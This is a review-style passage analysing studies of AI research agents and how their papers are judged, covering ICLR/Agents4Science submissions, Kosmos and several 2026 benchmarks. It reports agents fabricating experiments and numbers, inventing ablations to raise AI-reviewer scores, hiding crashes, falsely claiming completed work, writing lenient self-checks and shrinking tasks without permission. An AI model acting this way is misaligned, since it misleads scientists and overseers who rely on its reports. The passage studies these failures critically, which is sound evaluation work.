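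The organisers also searched the web for every reference. Of the 253 papers, 142 had at least one reference that the search did not find. A failed search does not prove that a reference is invented, but authors also reported many made-up or barely relevant citations.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers involved more human help, but their evidence is weak. They point out that papers that were at least 95% AI work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. However, that 14.9% is only about seven papers, and authors estimated the AI's share of the work themselves. Papers where AI did more than half of the work at every stage made up almost equal shares of submissions (56.7%) and acceptances (55.3%).

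### Ten papers that passed an AI screen

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people agree with AI reviewers about papers from several systems. The researchers took eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025, another large machine-learning conference, and reduced each to a specification with its hypotheses, experimental design and main findings. Six systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, each had to write a paper from every specification, using input adapted to that system.

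Of the 48 attempts, 3 produced nothing and 8 produced papers shorter than three pages. The other 37 went to an automated review service with three AI reviewers, which accepted 10. Each accepted paper then received three human reviews. The human reviewers had research experience in machine learning, and most had reviewed for major conferences. Unlike the ICLR reviewers, they knew that every paper was AI-generated. Gaddipati and colleagues disclosed this to prevent charitable readings, though it may also have made the reviewers harsher.

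The human reviewers were much less favourable than the AI ones. Every system's average rating fell between borderline reject and reject, and reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. (The abstract applies this figure to the accepted papers, but 59% of ten papers is not a whole number.) One paper that the AI reviewers had accepted still had blank placeholders for the names of its datasets and metrics, and all three of its human reviewers recommended strong rejection.

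The next table shows how strongly the human and AI scores for the ten papers correlated. The intervals are a standard approximation, calculated here from the published correlations.

| Score | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0.29 | −0.42 to 0.78 |
| Soundness | 0.77 | 0.27 to 0.94 |
| Clarity | 0.39 | −0.32 to 0.82 |
| Significance | 0.84 | 0.45 to 0.96 |

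Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can track people's judgments of soundness and significance but not of overall quality. But with ten papers, the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. A correlation also doesn't measure how strict each judge is. The AI reviewers could rank the papers' soundness in nearly the same order as people and still accept papers that people would reject, as they did here.

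The systems ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer agents might do better. None of the papers from the later version of The AI Scientist passed the automated screen.

### Better scores, more invention

*MLReplicate*'s reviewers worked mostly from the manuscripts. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) also checked papers against the underlying code and results. Their University of Tokyo system imitates a new research student. It receives one published paper with its code, looks for a weakness, and edits the code until the method beats the original.

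The team generated 18 papers, six for each of three published ones, and chose the best of each six by hand. DeepReviewer, a model trained to review papers, gave the chosen three an average of 5.75 out of 10. Papers from five other systems averaged between 2.75 and 4.50. Three papers by the later version of The AI Scientist, probably the same three that went to the ICLR workshop, had the lowest average.

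The three chosen papers were not always the highest-scoring ones. In one group, the team chose a draft that scored 6 over drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring drafts had more invented numbers and claims.

The chosen papers had faults as well, including irrelevant citations, ambiguous descriptions of the method, and statements about figures that went beyond what the figures showed. Two of the three described additional experiments that had never been run, although the team had told the writing agent not to do this. The invented experiments were in the analysis and ablation sections, which readers tend to check less closely than the main results.

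Feedback from AI reviewers encouraged fabrication. During development, when an AI reviewer said that a draft needed more ablation studies, the agent often made some up, and the score rose. Explicitly forbidding this was not enough. Giving the agent a detailed, structured summary of the real results helped more, but did not stop the fabrication completely.

Other errors began in the code. One project's task was to tell images of known categories from images of anything else. Researchers in this area usually test the two kinds in separate batches. The agent's method adjusted its scores using statistics from the whole batch, so the scores depended on which kind of image the batch contained, and the method's performance appeared to improve. Miyai and colleagues say an expert would recognise this mistake at once, but only an expert who looked at the code could be sure of catching it.

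The papers' explanations were not much help to a judge either. When a method did well, the writing agent added plausible but unsupported reasons for its success. The system keeps changing code until the numbers improve and never tests why a change worked. Miyai and colleagues admit that some of the gains may be luck and may not carry over to other data.

Agents4Science rejected papers from an earlier version of the system. Its AI reviewers considered the work sound and praised the thorough ablation studies, but objected to the small improvements, modest novelty, lack of comparisons with other methods and shallow theoretical justification. These are reasonable criticisms of the papers as written, but the reviewers could not have told from the text whether the ablation studies had been run.

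### Whether the experiments took place

A careful reader can find contradictions, missing baselines and unlikely numbers in a manuscript. But if the results are plausible and consistent, the reader cannot tell whether the agent ran the experiment, ran a different one, or made up the numbers.

CycleResearcher, one of the systems in *MLReplicate*, generates text but cannot run experiments, so any new experimental results in its papers were made up. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate of the four systems that reached human review. They also rated its papers slightly higher than those of the other systems. The sample was only a handful of papers, some of which may have needed few experiments, but the result suggests that well-written fabrications are hard to detect by reading.

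In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents' results were invalid. Their benchmark has 201 research tasks based on workshops at major machine-learning conferences. For the experiments, they gave ten of these tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than the experiment described. The paper's widely quoted figure of 80% comes from these ten tasks and is a rough estimate for one agent from early 2025.

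According to the logs, when a program crashed or a component was missing, the agent often made up the missing numbers and carried on without reporting the failure. It did so even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results.

Ten experienced conference reviewers also assessed papers from the benchmark, with two reviewers per paper. They sometimes caught invented results because the numbers made no sense. One pointed out that random sampling should score about 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. An AI judge that also examined the code and logs found more cases. Its average soundness score was 3.73 out of 10, compared with 4.42 from the human reviewers. The human reviewers mostly read the papers, so making the code available may not help much if reviewers don't have time to look at it.

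In a second test, Chen and colleagues compared their agent with the later version of The AI Scientist on the same ten tasks. Two AI judges looked for invented results, methods that the code did not implement, false citations and mathematical errors. Human annotators checked the evidence only for the problems the judges had flagged, so they may have missed others. Both agents invented results and described unimplemented methods in more than half of the tasks, and almost all of The AI Scientist's papers had both problems.

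These papers were single attempts with no selection, whereas Lu and colleagues had checked the code before choosing what to submit to ICLR. The successful workshop paper may have owed much to that check. Without one, reviewers of AI-written papers would need to inspect the code and logs themselves, or rely on someone who already knows the problem well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Researchers reviewed papers that agents had written on questions from the researchers' own work, while others analysed the agents' logs.

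## Kosmos: a research report checked one statement at a time

Reviewers of AI-written papers often had no way to tell whether an experiment had taken place. Kosmos, an AI agent that the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, addresses this by citing either a published paper or a notebook with the code it ran for every statement in its reports. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a test in which scientists checked 102 of its statements individually.

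A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, such as explaining why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. Kosmos works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, which analyse the data or search the literature, and adds summaries of the results to a shared store that the developers call a world model. It uses this store to choose the next tasks. An average run includes 166 data analyses, which use 42,000 lines of code in total, and 36 literature searches, which cover 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports with about 25 claims each.

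### Checking the statements

The developers took the 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them into three types, depending on whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or interpretation (drawing a conclusion from other findings). Expert scientists then marked each statement "supported", "refuted" or "unsure", using a different method for each type.

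| Type of statement | What the expert did | Supported | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same data with their own code | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | Searched for papers that confirmed or contradicted it | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the inference was reasonable, assuming the findings behind it were correct | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
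| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

Mitchener and colleagues give only the percentages, but no other counts fit them. The intervals treat the statements as independent. Because the statements all come from three reports, the intervals understate the uncertainty about Kosmos's other reports.

The experts had the report for context but were instructed not to open its links, so their verdicts did not rely on Kosmos's code or on the papers it cited. When an expert answered "unsure", the team found out why. If the statement was unclear or lacked information, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, so the 79.4% is based partly on statements the team had clarified. The paper does not explain what happened to statements when the expert was unsure because they could not do the analysis. If the team dropped those statements, the remaining sample was easier to check.

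The paper calls the experts independent but does not say how many there were or how the team chose them. It credits ten of its co-authors with evaluating Kosmos's output, without making clear whether they took part in this test or only in the survey described below.

### Why interpretation scored lowest

Two of the published examples come from the mouse experiment. Researchers had activated neurons that regulate body temperature in two groups of mice. One group cooled into a state like torpor, while the other stayed warm because its housing was heated. The control group had no activation.

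In the first example, Kosmos found that two substances, betaine and carnosine, rose together only in the cooled mice. It inferred that the increase depended on temperature and that activating the neurons alone did not cause it. The expert marked the statement as supported because the warm mice had received the same activation and the main difference between the groups was temperature.

The other example was about polyunsaturated fats, which keep cell membranes fluid in the cold. Their share of one class of membrane fats was 31.0% in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes' function. The expert accepted the numbers but marked the interpretation as refuted. The control mice, at 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either group, and a change of one percentage point might be too small to affect a membrane.

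Mitchener and colleagues suggest that interpretation scored low because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones. The evaluators also noted that Kosmos makes excessively strong claims. An interpretation also has to rule out other explanations, and the dataset may not allow this. For example, Kosmos tried to show that the cooled mice were recycling nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) rather than making new ones. But the dataset contained only the amounts present at one time, and settling the question would require measuring how fast each process ran.

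If all statements had been equally likely to pass, a gap this large between interpretations and the other types would occur only about 2% of the time. Some of the eight refuted interpretations may still reflect differences of opinion, because experts have more room to disagree about whether an inference is reasonable than about a correlation. Mitchener and colleagues do not report how often raters agreed with each other.

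### Novelty, depth and labour saved

In a separate survey, scientists from collaborating academic groups read Kosmos's reports, counted the findings they thought valuable, and estimated how long their own labs would have taken to produce them. For a 20-cycle run, seven estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. The scientists rated the valuable findings as moderately to completely novel and the reasoning behind them as moderately to highly deep. They rated only findings they had already judged valuable, so the ratings are weak evidence about a typical finding.

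The number of cycles quadrupled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, but the estimated time only roughly doubled. The developers nonetheless describe the scaling as linear. In a post announcing the system, also titled *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say that longer runs are more likely to go down "rabbit holes", such as chasing spurious correlations.

The developers made a second estimate from the amount of work in a run, assuming that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis. For an average run, this gives 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. The total includes papers and analyses that led nowhere, many of which a scientist might have skipped. Rodriques and Hinks support the estimate by noting that people had already made three of the paper's seven discoveries, and that each took about four months.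 They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of that time the scientists spent on the discovery itself.

None of these estimates subtracts the time spent checking Kosmos's output and finding the valuable parts, work that Mitchener and colleagues say takes a lot of time and expert knowledge. The developers also ran the whole evaluation themselves, several of the collaborating scientists are co-authors, and the company was selling runs for $200 each at launch.

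### What the links to code are worth

The links make it easy to see where a number in a Kosmos report came from. One refuted statement was that polyunsaturated fats and carnosine had a very strong negative correlation in the warm mice. The expert found only a weak correlation that was not significant, and suspected that Kosmos had mixed up the values of some of the mice. The expert had to redo the analysis to discover this. A reader with the notebook could look for the mix-up directly, but would have to read the code, because rerunning it would reproduce the mistake.

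The experts did not use the links, so their verdicts don't show how often a paper or notebook supports the statement that cites it, or how much time the links save.

The 79.4% figure also gives a minor detail as much weight as the main finding. Rodriques and Hinks write that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate, but 83 of the 102 statements were individual results or facts from the literature. The interpretations are closer to what scientists usually mean by a conclusion, and only 57.9% of those were accurate. A conclusion may also depend on several statements. If it depends on two data statements and one interpretation, and errors are independent, all three will be right about 42% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, and a conclusion can be right even if a statement supporting it is wrong, but the example shows how a report with mostly accurate statements could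 still reach the wrong conclusion.

In one of the seven discoveries, Kosmos found that the genes for flippases, proteins that keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell membrane, were less active in certain neurons in ageing mice. It proposed that the fat then appears on the outside, where it signals immune cells in the brain to eat the neuron. The team found the same changes in gene activity, though smaller, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in human data. These checks support the first step of the argument, but they do not show that the fat reached the surface or that immune cells removed any neurons because of it. Rodriques and Hinks said at launch that laboratory tests were still under way.

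Mitchener and colleagues also had Kosmos's own data analysis agent repeat the analysis five times on the original data, and it agreed every time. This is weaker evidence, because the same agent could make the same mistake on every attempt.

### An outside audit

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested Kosmos's main hypotheses in three projects on how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and compared its result with those from thousands of randomly chosen genes or sets of genes. If random genes predicted the outcome equally well, the data did not favour the genes Kosmos had named.

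| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random genes or sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the response of p53, a protein that helps cells deal with such damage | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down a group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
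| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients (0.5 is guessing) | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat count one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain result (the twelve genes) and one false result (p53). They consider the twelve genes uncertain because 37% of random gene sets were linked to at least as large a difference in risk between patients. Their count leaves out OGT, which also failed. With OGT included, two of the four claims had no support.

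The audit's verdicts on p53 and CDO1 are probably too firm. The p53 claim was tested on only four cell lines, where even a perfect rank correlation would have a p-value of 0.083, so the data could hardly have confirmed the claim and don't refute it. CDO1 did better than almost all random genes, but that comparison does not account for how Kosmos found it. Searching 10,000 genes for high correlations would turn up about 39 that did as well. The audit also used the same datasets as Kosmos, so CDO1 still needs a test on new data.

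Three projects are too few to estimate how often Kosmos's main claims hold, and the results may not apply to newer versions. Edison Scientific now calls the earlier version "Legacy Kosmos". That version sent tasks to specialised agents with hand-made tools, but the company says models in 2026 write code well enough not to need them.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the result

Checking statements can miss cases where an agent gives a correct answer that its data do not support. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test that removed the gene TMPRSS2 from a dataset and then asked about it. A Claude Sonnet model reported that the gene was missing and that it was answering from prior knowledge with low confidence, but the benchmark still gave it full marks. When the researchers added the option of saying that the data were insufficient, the same model chose that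 option, so the answer format had partly caused the problem.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents reach their results. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that prompt a model and pass its requests to tools. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution by adding reagents to a limited sample.

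The best agents scored close to full marks on guided tasks with a known procedure, but below 60% on the hardest versions of ion identification and of working out a molecule's structure from spectra. In a statistical model of success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a balanced sample of runs as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and link the steps that depended on each other. The links showed, for example, whether an agent ever used a piece of evidence after collecting it.

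| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent collected evidence and carried on without using it | 68% |
| Agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| Agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Agent revised a belief after evidence against it | 26% |
| Agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

One of the models under test did the labelling, but in a check on 25 runs it agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. It is less clear what the percentages mean for reliability, because agents ignored evidence more often in tasks with a known procedure (82% of runs) than in hypothesis-driven ones (60%), yet did better on the former. Ignoring a tool's output may do little harm when the next step is already fixed. The labels also cover only what the agent wrote down, which may not accurately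 reflect how the model reached its answer. The study judges agents against norms of good scientific practice, which scientists' own working notes might also break fairly often.

Ríos-García and colleagues did not test Kosmos, so these percentages can't be carried over to it. But they did measure whether agents succeed repeatedly, which the check of Kosmos's statements could not. On ion identification and molecular structure, an agent had a less than 5% chance of succeeding in all six attempts. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs of Kosmos may also fail to reach the same discoveries, and that its research directions depend on how the user words the objective.

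## Scientists judging agents' work on their own research questions

Scientists who have worked on a research question themselves are best placed to judge whether a report answers it, which the experts who checked Kosmos's statements one at a time did not have to do. Two studies from 2026 let such scientists set the standard. In one, they reviewed an agent's finished paper as they would a conference submission. In the other, before any agent started, they wrote down what a successful paper would have to do, and an AI judge then applied their conditions.

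### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their design a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review what the agent produces. The agent cannot find the authors' answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the problem.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper studies whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data after reading some labelled examples. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped but not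 when the data have changed harmlessly.

The authors worded the questions without hinting at a solution and helped set the budgets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors, access to the open web, and six days. The team intervened three times: to fix a software bug, to add the sixth day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

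| Score | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

On the TabPFN question, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's outputs, which Nguyen recognised as either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. The alarm beat two established detectors on artificially altered data. On data with natural changes, its score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, and the agent had not run the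 established detectors on that data. The agent had also written its own version of one of the detectors although the original code was public, so even the alarm's advantage on artificial data is doubtful.

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas submission, objected that the agent had picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and that its results did not hold with ten. The agent had measured traits mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. Since it had trained the model on text full of such words, a high count might only mean that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The agent also conceded, in the paper's main result, that changing the model's weights worked no better than the existing method of adjusting its internal activity while it runs.

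Both reviewers had trouble working out what the agent had done, even after the rewrite. Africa found the prose so hedged that it hid the findings. Nguyen praised the paper for documenting its limitations, sometimes to excess, but could not tell which points were important. Such caveats help a reviewer see which claims to distrust, but they did little to help either of them understand the results.

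Both reviewers were impressed by the literature search and the engineering, and said the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa singled out the surprising result that a model trained on the style of misaligned answers did not start giving harmful ones. In Nguyen's experience, the internal signals the agent tested don't work, so he believed its negative results and rejected the conclusion it drew from them.

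The agent's logs show where the projects went wrong. In the Personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the TabPFN run, it ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly with small experiments on artificial data. AI reviewers then criticised its drafts, often for the same faults that Nguyen and Africa later found, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

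### How far to trust the two rejections

Nguyen and Africa knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way. They are also co-authors of the study, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Africa's notes show how a reviewer's own approach can affect a review. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he wrote that the submission missed the point of his team's paper, which was to create a space of traits that researchers could search when training future personas. The agent's instructions did not include that aim.

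However, most of the criticisms don't depend on a reviewer's sympathy for the original papers. Anyone can check whether a method matches an earlier one or whether six failed attempts prove that something is impossible. Both submissions also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. The scores are so far below the acceptance threshold that a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

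To check whether the scaffold had limited the model, the team also gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex, with the same time and money. An outer program restarted this agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a new AI review of its draft. The agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It improved on the earlier work by finding and using a real dataset with a natural change. Otherwise the team saw the same faults, including experiments that were too small and no original contribution. This makes the scaffold a less likely cause of those faults, but the run is weaker evidence than the two reviews because the team's account of it includes no scores from the original authors.

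The study used only two questions, both from machine learning, so it gives little evidence of how often agents succeed. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The study's main contribution is its detailed account of the ways well-equipped agents fail.

### Conditions written before the work

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, used 15 research problems and set the standard in advance. Ten scientists, almost all current or former staff of US national laboratories, each proposed one or more unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science, and every project needs only a computer.

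In about half of the problems, the agent has to find a better method, for example by replacing a hand-designed description of how atoms are arranged in a metal with one learned from data. The remaining problems are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

Each scientist described the follow-up in two or three sentences and listed conditions for success. Claude Opus 5 expanded these notes into a full task description and two rubrics, which the scientists then edited line by line. They made 112 edits across 15 problems, or only seven or eight per problem. One scientist had asked for improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the final version required a substantial speed-up on at least four. Another edit corrected the AI's account of a figure in the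 original paper. The scientists therefore approved the standard, but the AI wrote much of its wording.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 2 | 15 |
| Had people already answered them? | Yes, in unpublished papers | No |
| Standard for success | Conference review form, filled in afterwards | Rubrics for each problem, written beforehand and disclosed to the agent |
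| Who judged | The original authors | An AI judge, compared with the scientists on a sample |
| Who checked the code and logs | The research team | The AI judge |

Telling the agent the conditions is fairer, because in the shadow evaluation it could fail to meet an aim that nobody had told it about. Disclosure also stops a judge from changing the standard after seeing the work. The drawback is that the agent can treat the conditions as a checklist. GLM 5.3, one of the agents tested, reported that its paper had passed 21 out of 21 checks, but these covered files and pages, and the paper's methods were still in the wrong place.

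The agents received the original paper with its code and data, and had no time limit. Whenever one stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to look over its work, up to five times. Each submission consisted of a paper, code and execution logs. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then answered a list of small questions under three headings:

- **Integrity:** can a reader trust the submission, whatever it reports? For example, do the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs?
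- **Completeness:** did the agent deliver everything the task required, such as training logs and a plan written before the experiments?
- **Sufficiency:** does the work meet the scientist's conditions for success?

Under strict grading, a submission passes a check only if it passes every item, while a more lenient version requires 90%. A valid submission has to pass all three checks under strict grading.

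### None of 135 submissions valid

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, and none of their 135 submissions was valid. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, passed both integrity and completeness, and none passed sufficiency. The last four columns of the table count submissions out of 15, and "direction items" covers both completeness and sufficiency.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Integrity (strict) | Integrity (90%) | Completeness (90%) | Sufficiency (90%) |
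|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
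| GLM 5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and false claims of completed work (68). Many submissions had more than one failure. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions as "not honest", which goes further than their evidence. In *Beyond fabrication*, an outside re-analysis of the same judgments, annotators traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A number from the wrong run can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, but it may result from careless bookkeeping. Checking only that each number exists somewhere in the files would have missed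 87–95% of these errors.

The two studies seem to disagree about Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues read its logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, while all 15 of its submissions to *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check. The criteria were partly different, because a single mismatch between paper and code is enough to fail that check. In the shadow evaluation, the main agent was also told to double-check its helpers, and it caught five invented or misreported results before they reached a final draft. But nine of the 15 submissions falsely claimed that work was complete, which is more than a technicality, so the different criteria can't explain the whole disagreement.

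Newer models did much better on the integrity items. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of them and Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%. The gain on the direction items was smaller, from 66.8% to 80.0%. If this continues, false reporting may soon be a minor reason for agents to fail, and the quality of their science will matter more.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions to find out what had gone wrong. They drew these from an earlier set of 105, which probably did not include the two newest agents. In 58 of the 64, the agent checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It built its completeness check from that program's list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete.

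In 34 of the logs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall without fixing it. The Claude agent in the shadow evaluation did something similar when AI reviewers criticised its drafts. In 21 logs, the agent reduced the task without permission. For example, GLM 5.3 used 16 filters for an image-processing experiment that called for 64, because it expected the full version to take too long, although it had no deadline.

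More time would probably not have helped the agents much. Across different problems attempted by the same agent, longer runs passed no more items than shorter ones. Kirgis and colleagues likewise expected extra time to produce a longer paper with the same weaknesses.

### How harsh strict grading is

An agent can get nearly everything right and still have most of its submissions fail if a submission must pass every rubric item. With 50 independent items and a 98% chance of passing each, a submission passes all of them with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At 95% per item, the probability falls to 8%.

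The items are not independent, because one missing log can fail several at once. This clustering lets more submissions pass every item than the formula predicts for the same average. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of integrity items and passed every item on 11 of 15 papers, which is the result expected from about 14 independent items. The equivalent number is about 13 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other six agents passed 54–67% of items, and at those rates only about 1–4% of submissions would pass even eight independent items. It was therefore close to inevitable that none of their submissions would pass every item, and this result doesn't show which of the six is more reliable.

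Errors by the judge also matter more under this rule. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of items at random, a flawless submission with 50 items would be rejected 64% of the time. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by running the judge four times and requiring each item to pass at least three times.

Strict grading can be defended on the grounds that these conditions are all necessary, so failing any one should disqualify a submission. This is convincing for a false claim about an experiment, but less so for some of the required records, such as a timestamped plan, which make the work easier to audit but which many good published papers lack. Missing or inadequate files and records were the most common fault, found in 128 submissions. The judge found that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets the scientists had set, and found no such fault in the other 52.

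Nobody has yet carried out these follow-ups, so there is no human score for comparison, and nobody knows whether every target is achievable. For example, one condition for the metals problem was to match an existing method's accuracy with at most half of its training data, which may be impossible.

Strict grading explains why the score is exactly zero, but the agents would also have done badly under a more lenient rule. If 90% of items were enough, Astra could have at most four submissions that passed all three checks, Claude Opus 5.5 at most three, and GPT-5.6 Sol at most one. The total would be at most 8 out of 135, or 6%.

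### An AI judge that also competes

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own, and came first. Language models sometimes grade their own text more highly, and when grading, a model may also miss mistakes it made when writing. The result doesn't prove favouritism, but Astra's lead over the Claude models is less secure than the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to 5.5, because Astra was not grading its own work in that comparison.

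Lee and colleagues had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times, and chose Astra because it was more consistent.

| All four runs agreed on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Passing integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
| Passing all three checks | 100% | 98.1% |
| The rating of an integrity item | 87.6% | 92.7% |
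| The rating of a direction item | 89.7% | 94.9% |

Astra's perfect agreement in the second and third rows is less impressive because it passed none of the 52 submissions at those stages. Its 86.5% agreement on integrity means that seven submissions got different verdicts from different runs. That is a lot if the 52 resemble the full set, in which 21 of 135 passed, because only about eight of the 52 would then pass.

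With Claude as the judge, the headline number of valid submissions might not have been zero. Agreement of 98.1% means the four Claude runs disagreed about one submission out of 52, so at least one run must have judged it valid. Eleven submissions passed both integrity and completeness in at least one of Claude's runs. Claude's verdicts may have varied more partly because it is more lenient, which would put more submissions near the borderline.

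*Beyond fabrication* supports the same conclusion. It regraded 30 submissions with a model from another company, using the benchmark's own prompts and rubrics, and twice as many passed the integrity check. The count of 114 failures therefore depends partly on the choice of judge. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which is some reassurance about favouritism, although the researchers say the sample is too small to establish a stable ranking.

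### Agreement with the scientists

Lee and colleagues compared the AI judge with the scientists who had set the problems. Each scientist read three submissions on their own problem, one each by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without knowing which agent wrote which. For each submission, they were asked whether it met the goal of the follow-up, what major weaknesses they would raise as a reviewer, and whether it was "anywhere near" the quality or impact of their original paper. The wording of the last question somewhat encourages a negative answer.

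The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms. For each one, they recorded whether any rubric item covered it and, if so, whether the judge's verdict matched the scientist's. The counts in the middle columns below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Question | Scientists' criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed | Share of covered | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
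| Did it meet the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 | 83.2% | 78% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 | 63.6% | 48% |

Lee and colleagues conclude from the complete agreement in the first row that rubrics written in advance reproduce the judgments scientists make after reading a paper. They do not say how many of the 41 judgments were favourable, but probably none was. Their table counts all 41 as criticisms, and the judge had failed every submission by these three agents on sufficiency. If they compared overall verdicts, the scientists' judgments must all have been unfavourable too. A few could have been favourable only if they compared item by item.

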